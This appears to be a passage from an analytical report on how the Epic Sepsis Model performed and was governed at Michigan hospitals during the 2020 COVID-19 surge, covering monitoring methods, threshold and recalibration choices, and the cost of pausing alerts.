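Yang and colleagues caution that these results do not directly reflect the performance of the commercial products. They could not find all of the ESM's inputs in their data, and their patients were all in intensive care, while Michigan's alerts went to ordinary wards. The study's most striking result, the fall from 0.729 to 0.525, came from a different type of model than the ESM. The logistic version is the better comparison, and its accuracy fell by less than 0.01 a year. Drift at that speed might help explain why the ESM was mediocre before the pandemic, but it could not have made a noticeable difference in three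 weeks.

### What this implies for the ESM in April 2020

Evidence from other models makes a modest fall in the ESM's AUROC more likely than a collapse. The Munich models' AUROCs fell by about 0.03 to 0.05 on average, and a similar drop would have taken the ESM from 0.63 to roughly 0.59. The loss of planned surgery patients could have lowered it further. But Michigan's other Epic model ranked COVID-19 patients well, and so did the ESM in the work that Kamran and colleagues cite. Results from other models, hospitals or outcomes can't show how much the ESM's AUROC changed, especially since the ESM relied more than most of these models on what doctors ordered.

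PPV could have changed much more, roughly halving or nearly doubling, depending mostly on whether viral sepsis counts as sepsis. This estimate assumes that 12% of ordinary alerts were correct, as in the pre-pandemic validation, and that between 410 and 741 of the 1,363 daily alerts across the 24 hospitals three weeks into the surge were extra. If every extra alert was false, PPV fell to between 5.5% and 8.4%. If 28% of the extra alerts were correct, matching the proportion of COVID-19 hospitalizations with viral sepsis in the Massachusetts study, PPV rose to between 17% and 21%. These figures are rough because the 12% refers to whole hospitalizations and the alert counts refer to days.

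## What monitoring could have shown, and when

Michigan was monitoring the ESM in April 2020, if monitoring includes listening to staff. Nurses noticed and reported the extra alerts, and a committee with authority over the model acted within a month of the first COVID-19 patient. The claim that nobody was watching can apply only to automated monitoring, in which software tracks a model and warns someone when its behavior changes.

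There is only indirect evidence on whether the hospital had automated surveillance of its alerts. Wong and colleagues mention only nursing reports as the reason for the pause, and they later counted alerts partly to find out whether the number matched those reports, which a hospital already charting its alerts would have known. The data for a chart existed, since the software had been scoring patients at all 24 hospitals since at least November 2019.

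The letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* uses Michigan as an example of both a model malfunction and its detection. It advises clinicians to notice when a model's predictions disagree with their own judgment, citing the sepsis alerts as an example. It also advises governance teams to make concerns easy to report and to tell the person who reported one what happened next. For new diseases and other unexpected events, its checklist recommends that committees monitor performance and keep channels open for clinicians' reports.

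### Inputs, outputs, accuracy and staff reports

A hospital can monitor a model's input data, its scores and alerts, its accuracy, or staff reports about it. The times in this table are rough.

| What the hospital monitors | What it needs | How soon a change can show |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as age, fever or antibiotic orders | Patient records and a baseline period | Days to two weeks |
| Outputs, such as scores, alerts and dismissed alerts | A log of scores or alerts and a baseline period | Days to two weeks |
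| Accuracy | Each patient's outcome, under one definition of sepsis | Weeks to months |
| Staff reports | A known place to report, and someone who responds | Days, if staff notice the problem |

The idea of monitoring outputs predates 2020. *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) reviewed five years of firing rates for 226 alert rules, using graphs and statistical process control, a method that flags values outside the usual range. It found 21 possible anomalies in 8,300 alert-months. Alerts from a prediction model can be counted in the same way as alerts from a simple rule.

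A hospital can also track how often staff dismiss alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an institution with 1,500 kinds of alert that interrupted staff, 11 of which accounted for nearly half of all overrides (alerts that staff did not accept or acknowledge). Override rates rose sharply for three of the 11 and were stable for the other eight, but both groups averaged about 95%, so a hospital would have had to follow the rates over time to tell them apart. A rising override rate for the ESM could have shown that nurses were giving up on its alerts, but not whether the patients had sepsis.

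Staff reports can miss a drop in alerts, because people notice too many alerts much more readily than too few. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, found that alert systems often malfunction for long periods, and that an alert's failure to fire is particularly difficult to detect. If COVID-19 had lowered patients' scores and stopped the ESM from alerting, Michigan's nurses might have had nothing to report. Yet many hospitals have little besides staff reports to rely on. In interviews at an Australian health district for *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, members of the informatics team said they had difficulty finding system errors unless clinicians brought cases to them.

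### A control chart for the alerts

The weekly figures from the 24-hospital count make it possible to estimate when automated monitoring would have given a warning. A control chart compares each new value with the mean and standard deviation of a baseline period. A common rule is to investigate any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. In the eight weeks before the first case, the alert share had a mean of 9.0% and a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points, so

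upper limit = 9.0 + 3 × 0.43 = 10.3%

The same calculation works for the alert count and the census.

| Measure | Baseline mean | Standard deviation | Limit | First week beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 10,194 | 113 | below 9,854 | Day 0 (9,830) |
| Alert share | 9.0% | 0.43 points | above 10.3% | Day 7 (10.6%) |
| Alerts per day | 921 | 42 | above 1,047 | Day 21 (1,363) |

The alert share crossed its limit in the week that started on day 7, and a hospital would have had the full week's figures at the end of day 13. Michigan paused its alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization. On these figures, a chart of the alert share would have given a warning one to two weeks before the pause.

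A weekly chart of the alert count would have been too late to help. Alerts averaged 1,042 a day in the week starting on day 14, five below the chart's limit. The count passed the limit the following week, but that week's figures would not have been complete until the end of day 27, when Michigan had probably already switched off the alerts. The nurses noticed the problem at least as early as the chart would have shown it. Daily figures could have given an earlier signal, but they vary more, so the limit would have to be higher.

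The alert share gave an early warning because the census had fallen by about 1,600 patients. In the week that the share crossed the limit, there were 911 alerts a day, slightly fewer than the baseline average of 921. With the usual number of patients, the share would have been an ordinary 8.9%. A chart of the census alone would have given a signal a week earlier. The alert-share chart would have detected a change in the patient population, which hospital leaders already knew about because they had canceled the operations themselves, but it could not have shown that the model was failing.

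The signal could still have been a useful reason to review the flagged patients at the end of day 13, before the large rise in alerts began. A committee meeting then could have asked how alerts would change if the wards filled with feverish patients, and decided in advance how many alerts its staff could handle.

The 10.3% limit is imprecise because it is based on only eight baseline values. The usual 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.28 to 0.88 percentage points, which would put the limit anywhere between 9.9% and 11.7%. The 10.6% in the week starting on day 7 falls within that range, so it may or may not exceed the limit. The 15.2% in the next week is well above the whole range.

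Nobody could have seen this chart at the time, either, because the researchers had to wait until afterward to combine the 24 hospitals and line them up by the date of each one's first case. A single hospital's data are also noisier. The average hospital in the study had about 425 patients, so chance alone would move its alert share by about 1.4 percentage points from one day to another. Weekly averages are only somewhat steadier. With this noise added to the variation in the combined figures, the limit for such a hospital would be roughly 11% to 13%. If its alert share followed the overall pattern, data from the week starting on day 14 would have triggered the warning, leaving at most a week before the pause.

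Control charts also produce false alarms. If a measure is normally distributed and its baseline is well known, about one value in 370 falls outside the three-sigma limits by chance. A hospital with 100 such charts, checked weekly, would have about 14 false signals a year, and someone would have to investigate each one. Wider limits would reduce that work but delay real warnings.

### Shift detection at seven Toronto hospitals

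More elaborate methods look for changes in many inputs at once. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested one such method on records from 143,049 patients on general medical wards in Toronto. Their model predicted each day whether a patient would die in the hospital within two weeks. They trained it on patients from 2010 to 2018 and simulated its use on patients from 2019 and 2020.

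The method can be used without knowing which patients died. Comparing 91 inputs directly is difficult, so the researchers passed each patient's data through a neural network trained to predict death. They then compared the network's outputs between two groups of patients using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. They had chosen this combination because it was the best at detecting artificial changes, such as random noise, that they added to the data. A hospital could do something similar with the ESM by comparing the whole distribution of scores between two periods, including the scores below 6 that are left out of a count of alerts.

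The test found no shift when the researchers compared pandemic patients as a group with earlier patients, probably because the calmer months of the pandemic hid the change. When they used a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time, the test found shifts in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. They chose 14 days partly because the average stay was just under two weeks. A shorter window responds faster but contains fewer patients, and the test worked best with 1,000 encounters. Michigan had about 2,900 hospitalizations a month in normal times, so it would have needed about ten days to reach 1,000.

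The signal in Toronto came in the same month as the pause at Michigan. The two places had different outbreaks, so the dates cannot be compared precisely, but they give no reason to think that this kind of software would have been much faster than the nurses.

A detected shift also does not always worsen a model's performance. In *Diagnosing and remediating harmful data shifts*, an earlier version of their study, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues called any statistically significant shift harmful. By that standard they found a harmful shift when they applied a model to patients aged 45 to 64, but the model's AUROC did not fall. In the final version, the method found no shift when two Toronto hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, a change that Finlayson and colleagues list as a possible cause of dataset shift. At another hospital, changes in how many D-dimer and BNP tests (blood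 tests for clotting and heart failure) staff ordered did produce shifts, and the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12.

Subasri and colleagues also used the detector to decide when to retrain the model. Retraining after a detected shift worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule or leaving the model unchanged during the pandemic. However, the reported AUROC gain of 0.44 over the unchanged model is hard to believe. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model could have scored no more than 0.56, barely better than chance, yet the paper gives values between 0.75 and 0.87 for the main groups of diagnoses. The 0.44 may be a typing error. The earlier version also reported that retraining helped but did not include this number.

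### Why accuracy takes longer to measure

A hospital can count a day's alerts that evening, but the outcomes may take much longer to learn. According to the earlier Toronto paper, deaths are uncommon enough that a hospital may need many months of data to detect a change in a model's performance. Sepsis alerts accumulate faster than deaths, so the main delays are in finding out who had sepsis and in reading the records.

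By a standard calculation, Michigan would have needed to review about 200 flagged patients for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in PPV from 12% to 6%. At 15 minutes per record, that would have taken 50 hours, during weeks when the people qualified to do it were badly needed on the wards. A sample of 50 would have been too small, since the expected number of sepsis cases would be six at the higher PPV and three at the lower, and chance could easily account for the difference. But from even 50 records, reviewers could have learned in a day or two how many flagged patients had COVID-19 and how many were already on ventilators, which was much of what the committee needed to know to judge whether the alerts were useful.

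Diagnosis codes would save the work of reading records, but hospitals assign the final codes at discharge. In Kamran and colleagues' data, half of the patients with sepsis stayed for more than 11 days. If a patient was admitted and triggered an alert on day 14, the final code would often not have been available until after day 25. When the committee made its decision, it would therefore have had very incomplete results for the first week of the rise. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues note that codes also don't record when a condition began, so in their study of two German hospitals they could not tell whether an alert had come before or after sepsis.

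At the German hospitals, the sepsis models' calibration shifted between years while their AUROCs stayed steady, so a dashboard that tracked only AUROC would have missed the change. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues concluded from a further analysis that the shift had not made the models less useful for clinical decisions. A shift in calibration is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself prove that a model has become harmful.

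In *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) argue that hospitals should check a model's accuracy continuously instead of validating it once. They propose recording each prediction and comparing it with the outcome as soon as the outcome is known, an approach called prequential testing. This avoids the delay of organizing a separate study, but hospitals must still wait for the outcome. They call the time between a change in the data and a response to it data-action latency. EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of death from heart surgery, quickly became outdated as results improved, but a new version appeared only some 13 years after the original. If Michigan's alerts followed the pattern of the 24 hospitals, the pause came no more than about two weeks after they began to rise.

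### When treatment changes the outcome

Treatment can make an accurate model look inaccurate, and the effect grows as the alerts prevent more harm. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert counts as a false alarm.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured how large this bias can become. They took a model that Cummings and colleagues had helped develop at Michigan to predict deterioration, and simulated treating flagged patients who had not been treated. For some of those who had deteriorated, they assumed that the treatment worked and removed the bad outcome from the data. As treatment became more common and more effective, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24 and the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.36 to zero, although the model's predictions did not change.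 The AUROC could fall below 0.5 because treatment removed bad outcomes only from patients with high scores, so most of the remaining ones were in patients with low scores.

That is an extreme case, since few treatments work nearly every time and staff do not act on every alert. To correct for the bias in ordinary use, Ansari and colleagues estimate how many outcomes the model's alerts prevented, then add them back:

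corrected PPV = observed PPV − E / (alert share)

E = (effect of treatment × share treated) after the model's introduction − (effect of treatment × share treated) before it

E is the model's effect on how common the outcome is, and is negative if the alerts prevent cases. The treatment effect is the average change in risk among treated patients.

As an invented example, suppose that a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients. Without any response to the alerts, 40 of the flagged patients and 40 of the others would develop sepsis, so the true PPV is 20% and the true sensitivity is 50%. The alerts lead doctors to treat 200 patients early instead of 100, and early treatment lowers a patient's risk by 15 percentage points on average. The additional treatment prevents 15 cases, so only 25 of the flagged patients develop sepsis. A simple evaluation would find a PPV of 12.5% and a sensitivity of 25/65,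 or 38%. The correction gives

E = (−0.15 × 0.20) − (−0.15 × 0.10) = −0.015

corrected PPV = 0.125 + 0.015 / 0.20 = 20%

Adding the 15 prevented cases back also restores the sensitivity to 40/80, or 50%. The share of unflagged patients who stay free of sepsis needs no correction, because the method assumes the model affects treatment only through its alerts.

Ansari and colleagues tested the correction in a simulation of a million patients and 100 clinicians. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected sensitivity was wrong by about 40% of its true value and the uncorrected PPV by about 65%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values, even when another new test was prompting the same treatment. The researchers knew the true values and set the treatment's effect themselves. A hospital would have to estimate that effect from its records,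 and the estimate will be wrong if doctors tend to treat the sickest patients for reasons the records do not capture.

The method does not yet fit the ESM because it works for models that make one prediction per patient or per stay, while the ESM recalculates its score several times an hour. It would have been especially hard to use in April 2020, when doctors in Michigan were changing how often they gave antibiotics from month to month.

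Some hospitals might try to solve the problem by adding treatment to the model's inputs. Ansari and colleagues warn that this can make the mismatch worse, because treatment often raises the predicted risk while lowering the actual risk. The ESM already uses treatment as an input.

The bias was probably small for the ESM at Michigan. Before the pandemic, only about 7% of patients with sepsis had an alert but no timely antibiotics, so the alerts had few chances to change the outcome. They may have had even fewer during the surge, because antibiotics cannot prevent organ failure caused by a virus. Alerts can also bias PPV upward by prompting the cultures and antibiotics that some definitions of sepsis rely on.

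The cleanest way to avoid the bias is to withhold alerts from randomly chosen patients and measure accuracy among them. Ansari and colleagues note that this is ethically difficult, because those patients may receive worse care once staff have come to depend on the alerts. Pausing alerts while the model keeps scoring withholds them from everyone. If the ESM kept scoring patients at Michigan after April 2020, as the later data suggest, the hospital has records from the surge in which no alert influenced treatment. Those records would be well suited to the missing test of accuracy.

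### How many hospitals check their models

No survey shows how many US hospitals were monitoring prediction models in 2020. The best-known figures are from 2023 and come from research led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota. McDill's *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (2025) summarizes the results for 2,425 hospitals, about 65% of which used predictive models. Among the hospitals that used them, 61% had evaluated their models locally for accuracy and 44% had done so for bias, which occurs when a model works less well for some groups of patients. Local evaluations were more common at hospitals with higher profit margins and at those that had built their own models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

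The other 39% may include hospitals that tested some of their models. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, a federal report based on the same annual survey, separates hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models from those that evaluated only some. In 2023, 63% had evaluated all or most for accuracy and another 17% had evaluated some or a few. For bias, 44% had evaluated all or most, the same percentage Nong reported. Her percentages therefore appear to count only hospitals that had tested all or most of their models. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* uses that stricter standard for the 2024 survey.

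The 2024 results were somewhat better, and they included monitoring after a model goes into use for the first time.

| Local evaluation in 2024 | All or most models | At least some models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 82% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 74% | 21% |
| Monitoring after introduction | 58% | 79% | 18% |

Only about 3% of hospitals using predictive models said they did no monitoring, but nearly a fifth did not know whether they did any. The person answering was usually the chief information officer or someone else with detailed knowledge of the hospital's technology, so it is worrying that so many did not know. The survey relies on hospitals' own descriptions, and about half of those invited in 2024 did not respond. A hospital that reviews its models once a year and one that charts alerts every day could both have answered yes, but only the daily chart could have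 detected a change like the one in spring 2020.

In Tradeoffs' *Lots of Hospitals Using AI, Few Testing for Bias* (2025), Nong said that hospitals already have quality and legal teams watching over clinical care, and that she was more concerned about billing and scheduling models, which get less scrutiny. She did not interpret her results as evidence of major clinical risk. The Michigan pause fits her point about clinical oversight, since people noticed the problem and stopped it without running a statistical test. But the pause also depended on having a committee to receive the complaint. Nong interviewed leaders at 13 academic medical centers and found that some had a standing committee that reviewed every AI tool, while at others a single person decided which tools to use.

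## Pausing, raising the threshold, recalibrating or retraining

A committee that learns of a surge in alerts can change which alerts staff receive or change the model. In 2020, any hospital using the ESM could change its alerts, usually within days. Only Epic could change the model then, and doing so takes weeks at best. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Response | What changes | What it can repair | Time needed | Open to an ESM customer in 2020? |
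|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Staff get no alerts, but scoring can continue | Excess workload | Hours | Yes |
| Higher threshold | The score that triggers an alert | Excess workload, or scores that are too high for everyone | Hours | Yes |
| Limits by ward or patient | Who can trigger an alert | Alerts of little use in one group | Days | Yes for wards, probably for patients |
| Silencing repeats | How soon a patient can trigger another alert | Repeats that tell staff nothing new | Hours to days | Yes |
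| Recalibration | The conversion of scores into probabilities | Predicted risks that are consistently too high or too low | Weeks, because it needs outcomes | Only in the form of a new threshold |
| Retraining | The weights, and sometimes the inputs | A changed link between inputs and sepsis | Months | No |

A hospital can pause alerts but leave the model running, which lets it record when each alert would have appeared. It loses that record if it shuts the model down completely. The *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* of a sepsis alert in Saudi Arabia describes a "masked" alert, which the record system generates but the treating team cannot see. MetroHealth in Cleveland did this with the ESM before the pandemic. In a 2019 trial, the hospital silenced alerts for the 313 patients in standard care but recorded when each would have appeared, according to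 ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*.

The checklist in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* recommends recalibration when a disease becomes more or less common, and retraining or redesign when the model is applied to new demographics. For new diseases and other unexpected events, it suggests temporary deactivation or retraining, depending on the cause. The letter attributes Michigan's alerts to demographic change, so under its own checklist the remedy was retraining. Michigan could not retrain the ESM because the original version had static coefficients. Deactivation was the only remedy on the checklist for a new disease that the hospital could carry out itself.

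In April 2020, nobody had enough COVID-19 patients with known outcomes to train a replacement model. With enough data, a hospital with its own data scientists could in principle have built one. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reported that Singh credited Epic in June 2021 with letting developers run their own models inside its record system.

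### Returning to 953 alerts a day

Three weeks into the surge, the 24 hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied had 1,363 alerts a day among 6,634 patients, so the model flagged the top 20.5% of patients by score. Suppose the hospitals had wanted to return to the 953 alerts a day they had three weeks before their first case. They would have had to flag only the top

953 / 6,634 = 14.4%

and drop 410 of the 1,363 alerts, or 30%.

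That target suits a rapid response team. For ward nurses, a better target is the earlier share of 9.4%, and restoring it would have cut alerts by 54%, to 622 a day. The right threshold would also have kept changing. Two weeks later there were 1,504 alerts a day, and returning to 953 would have required cutting 37% of them.

The published counts don't show which threshold would have produced these cuts, because they record only whether a score reached 6. A hospital could have found the threshold from its own log by sorting each patient's highest score for the day and reading off the value at the 14.4% mark.

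This calculation gives the number of alerts removed but not how many of them were correct. Suppose 12% of the 1,363 alerts, or 164, were for patients with sepsis, as in the pre-pandemic validation. Dropping the 410 alerts with the lowest scores could then have very different results, depending on how many of those 164 were among them.

| Invented scenario | Correct alerts lost | Correct alerts kept | PPV afterward |
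|---|---|---|---|
| The dropped alerts are all false | 0 | 164 | 17% |
| Correct alerts are spread evenly across scores | 49 | 115 | 12% |
| The dropped alerts are correct twice as often as average | 98 | 66 | 7% |

The last row is plausible, even though a higher score should mean a higher risk, if "correct" means that the alert concerned sepsis staff had not yet recognized. An antibiotic order raises the ESM's score, so many of the highest scores belong to patients whose doctors are already treating them. The patient with a hip fracture and unnoticed pneumonia might score 7, while the COVID-19 patient on a ventilator scores 30. A threshold of 10 would remove the useful alert and keep the redundant one. Kamran and colleagues found that the model ranked patients no better than chance before clinicians began to act. For patients nobody is treating yet, a higher threshold would therefore remove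 about the same share of real cases as of false alarms.

### When recalibration is only a new threshold

The simplest form of recalibration adds a constant, a, to every patient's log-odds:

new log-odds = old log-odds + a

If the odds of sepsis at every score are half what the model predicts, then a is the logarithm of 0.5, or −0.69. A score of 6 becomes 3.1, and a score of 11.3 becomes 6. Every patient's score falls, but the ranking stays the same. A hospital that recalibrates this way and keeps its threshold at 6 will therefore alert on the same patients as one that leaves the scores alone and raises the threshold to 11.3. The same is true of logistic recalibration, which also multiplies the log-odds by a positive number. Recalibration is still worthwhile if doctors read the score as a probability, but a hospital can get the same alerts by changing the threshold.

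A concept shift can change how patients should be ranked. In the earlier three-input model, a patient with fever and fast breathing scores 4.7, and a patient with only an antibiotic order scores 2.7. If so many people have viral fevers that a fever is no longer evidence of bacterial sepsis, the correct weight for fever is zero. The feverish patient should then score 2.2, below the patient with the antibiotic order. Changing the model's constant would shift both scores by the same amount and leave their order unchanged, so the model needs a new weight for fever.

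A hospital without access to the weights could partly correct the scores by using a separate constant for COVID-19 patients. In the same invented model, COVID-19 patients with all three signs scored 11.9, although only 3 in 100 developed sepsis. Subtracting 1.48 from their log-odds lowers the score to 3. If the same correction held at every score, the hospital could leave the scores unchanged and get the same alerts by using a threshold of 22 for COVID-19 patients and 6 for everyone else. It would need prompt coronavirus tests and an estimate of the difference in risk, which would have been a guess in early April 2020.

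### Evidence on updating models

Simple recalibration worked well for models that predicted survival among COVID-19 patients at Northwell Health, a hospital system in New York. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) used records of 34,912 patients admitted from March 2020 onward. They trained three types of model to predict 28-day survival, then followed the models through later waves. Survival rose from 77% in the earlier patients to 89% in the later ones, so a model that was never updated came to underestimate it.

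The software checked calibration in the latest 2,000 patients and moved forward 500 patients at a time. It updated the model whenever the average gap between predicted and observed risk exceeded 3 percentage points. These are the results for the researchers' own survival calculator in 25,677 later patients:

| Updating method | Average calibration gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 points | 0.758 |
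| New constant only | 2.1 points | 0.753 |
| Logistic recalibration | 1.6 points | 0.755 |
| New weights for the same inputs | 1.4 points | 0.749 |

A new constant removed more than four-fifths of the error, and new weights reduced it only slightly further. None of the methods improved the ranking of patients. One would expect these results if the main change was that fewer patients died, while the signs of a poor outlook stayed much the same. Levy and colleagues preferred logistic recalibration to new weights because it needs fewer patients.

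Michigan would have struggled to use the method in its first month, because the software needed a window of 2,000 patients and 28 days to learn each outcome. The researchers had also already used data from more than 9,000 COVID-19 patients to build and test the first version. Northwell's models had COVID-19 patients in their training data from the start, while the ESM had none.

Preparing a model for changes before they happen is harder. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, tried this with intensive care records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They trained neural networks to predict death, a long stay, the need for a ventilator, and sepsis. Models trained on patients from 2008 to 2010 did worse on patients from 2017 to 2019, and the drop was largest for sepsis, at 0.09 in AUROC. Among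 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, this meant about one more missed case.

The researchers compared two families of methods with ordinary training on all patients from 2008 to 2016. Domain generalization looks for patterns that hold in every past period, in the hope that they will hold in the next. Unsupervised domain adaptation also uses recent patients whose outcomes are unknown, which is attractive in a surge because a hospital has these patients' input data immediately. Guo and colleagues gave it between 100 and 1,500 such patients. Some versions did slightly better than ordinary training and others slightly worse, and increasing the number of recent patients didn't make a meaningful difference.

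Newer data with known outcomes helped more. Adding patients from 2011 to 2016 raised the AUROC by up to 0.049, and training on patients from 2017 to 2019 raised it by up to another 0.071. The data shifted over a decade, so the study can't show how well the methods would work during three weeks of COVID-19. It does suggest that a hospital would have had to wait for outcomes even with a more sophisticated algorithm.

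Retraining helped in Toronto during the pandemic, but it can backfire once a surge ends, as it did for the surgical model in Munich.

Replacing the model still leaves many false alarms. In their 2026 validation, Wong and colleagues ran the original ESM silently alongside version 2, which each hospital system had tuned to its own patients. When both versions detected 60% of sepsis cases, PPV was 7% to 14% for the original and 13% to 26% for version 2. They did not test version 2 without local tuning, so the results don't separate the effect of tuning from that of the new design.

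### Limiting alerts and silencing repeats

A hospital can restrict alerts to the places or patients where they are most useful. MetroHealth tested them only in the emergency department. *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients*, a later Columbia University trial with 25,668 participants, restricted alerts by patient. Its pop-up alerts appeared in Epic's record system but were triggered by the older inflammatory response criteria, not the ESM. They excluded patients who had tested positive for the coronavirus in the past seven days or were already being treated for sepsis.

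On a ward in April 2020, the seven-day rule would have removed many alerts for patients staff already knew were infected. It would also have hidden some new bacterial infections. The patient with a catheter infection on the ninth day in hospital might still have triggered an alert, because the positive test could by then have been too old for the rule to apply. The rule works only if test results arrive quickly. A hospital could instead silence alerts for anyone awaiting a result, but that group would include people with untreated bacterial pneumonia, who need the alerts most.

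The researchers counted at most one alert per patient per day, so silencing repeat alerts would have lowered the figure of 1,363 only if the silence lasted more than a day. Even a shorter silence could have spared nurses many notifications. In the pre-pandemic Michigan data, staff who reevaluated a patient every time the score exceeded 6 would have needed 109 evaluations to find one case of sepsis developing within four hours, Healthcare Innovation reported. They would have needed 15 if they responded only to the first alert and counted sepsis at any later point in the stay, though part of that drop comes from the longer time window. The PPV of 12% implies eight evaluations per case, so the result depends on the method of counting.

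However, silencing repeat alerts can block useful ones. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert from version 2 at three hospitals near Boston. The AUROC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Scores were most likely to cross the threshold in the first two hours after arrival, and an early false alarm could suppress a later alert just before sepsis began. The harm depends on whether staff keep watching a patient after the first alert. Ending the silence when a score rose sharply might avoid some of this harm, and would have produced a new alert for the catheter patient when the score went from 20 to 35.

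### What a pause costs

The pre-pandemic validation gives the best estimate of what Michigan lost by pausing the alerts. Over about ten and a half months, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics by three hours after onset. They made up 7% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis and averaged about four a week. At that rate, a four-week pause would have removed the alerts for about 16 such patients.

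The model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations to find those 183, or 38 for each one. At the checking times assumed earlier, staff would spend almost nine hours on checks for each patient whose treatment was late, even if they ignored all repeat alerts.

Most of those 183 alerts may also have been due to chance. Clinicians gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the 1,709 patients with sepsis whom the model missed, so about 684 were not treated in time. Adding the 183 makes 867 such patients. The model flagged 21% of them, compared with 39% of the patients with sepsis whom clinicians did treat in time. It flagged 18% of all hospitalizations, and picking the same number at random would have included about 157 of the 867, only 26 fewer than the model did. This slightly understates the model's advantage, because a random check would also have to come before the sepsis began.

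A rough estimate of the deaths caused by the pause assumes that 14.5% of the 16 patients would normally die, the rate for presumed bacterial sepsis in the Massachusetts study, and that each hour of delay multiplies that risk by 1.04. If every alert would have brought treatment forward by three hours, the pause caused about 0.3 extra deaths, and if by 12 hours, about 1.4. Staff would not have acted on every alert, so these figures are probably too high for ordinary times. During the surge there were fewer patients with ordinary infections, but overstretched staff may have missed more of them.

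Trials of sepsis alerts are another reason to worry about pausing them. At MetroHealth, the median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without them, and patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of the hospital, compared with 22.5. A pharmacist also received each alert, so the model's effect can't be separated from the pharmacist's. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies of various alert systems and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used them. All of this evidence comes from emergency departments, where patients have just arrived and treatment has often not begun.

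The closest evidence from wards is the SCREEN trial, which Critical Care Reviews summarizes. Five Saudi hospitals switched from masked to visible alerts one group of wards at a time between October 2019 and July 2021. The alerts used a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. Across 60,055 admissions, 3.2% of patients in the visible group died in the hospital, compared with 3.1% in the masked group. After adjustment for time period and ward, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts. Some adjustment was necessary because more patients in the visible group had COVID-19 (11.8% against 5.2%), but the benefit appears only after adjustment, so it depends on the statistical model being right. The visible group also had more dialysis, more *C. difficile* infections (a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on) and more emergency calls for collapsed patients.

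SCREEN doesn't settle what Michigan should have done. The researchers excluded wards while they were serving as COVID-19 intensive care units, when conditions were most like those in which Michigan's nurses complained. When alerts were visible, staff gave fluids to 14.4% of flagged patients within 12 hours, twice the rate when alerts were masked. The extra fluid is a drawback for COVID-19 patients with failing lungs.

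### Pause or higher threshold

The argument for raising the threshold instead of pausing is that it reduces the workload while keeping some warning in place. A pause removes every alert, including those for patients without COVID-19, for whom the model may have been working as well as before. Staff caring for many COVID-19 patients are also more likely to overlook a bacterial infection in someone else. A higher threshold is also consistent with Epic's objection that Michigan's setting of 6 was already low.

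The argument for raising the threshold is weaker for the ESM than for a model that ranks patients well, because the alerts that remain at a higher threshold are disproportionately about patients whose doctors have already acted. A committee in April 2020 also had no quick way to tell which alerts it was dropping, and it would have had to raise the threshold again as the surge grew. A pause was simple and easy to reverse, and it freed staff time immediately while probably causing few missed treatments. With fast coronavirus tests, a better choice might have been to silence the alerts only for patients known to have COVID-19. Going back to the older inflammatory response criteria would have made matters worse, since they count fever and fast breathing directly. Epic's nursing director said in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that, by the company's own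 analysis, the ESM alerted on 27% fewer patients than those criteria did.

### Switching the alerts back on

Wong and colleagues write that health systems must be able to "rapidly assess and disable" alerts, but they give no conditions for turning them on again. A fall in the number of COVID-19 patients is not enough to justify doing so, because it does not show whether the remaining alerts are useful. A pause without a review date can also last long after the reason for it has gone.

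The scores collected during a pause can provide most of the evidence. They show how many alerts each threshold would produce, which the committee can compare with the number its staff can answer. Reviewers can then read the records of about 200 patients who would have triggered an alert and count those who had sepsis that staff had not yet recognized and would have benefited from the usual response. The committee can compare the result with the pre-pandemic figure of 38 flagged patients for each late treatment. If the ratio is much worse, it has a reason to keep the alerts off or restrict them to certain patients. It should also check whether patients received antibiotics later during the pause, although the surge itself could have caused a delay.

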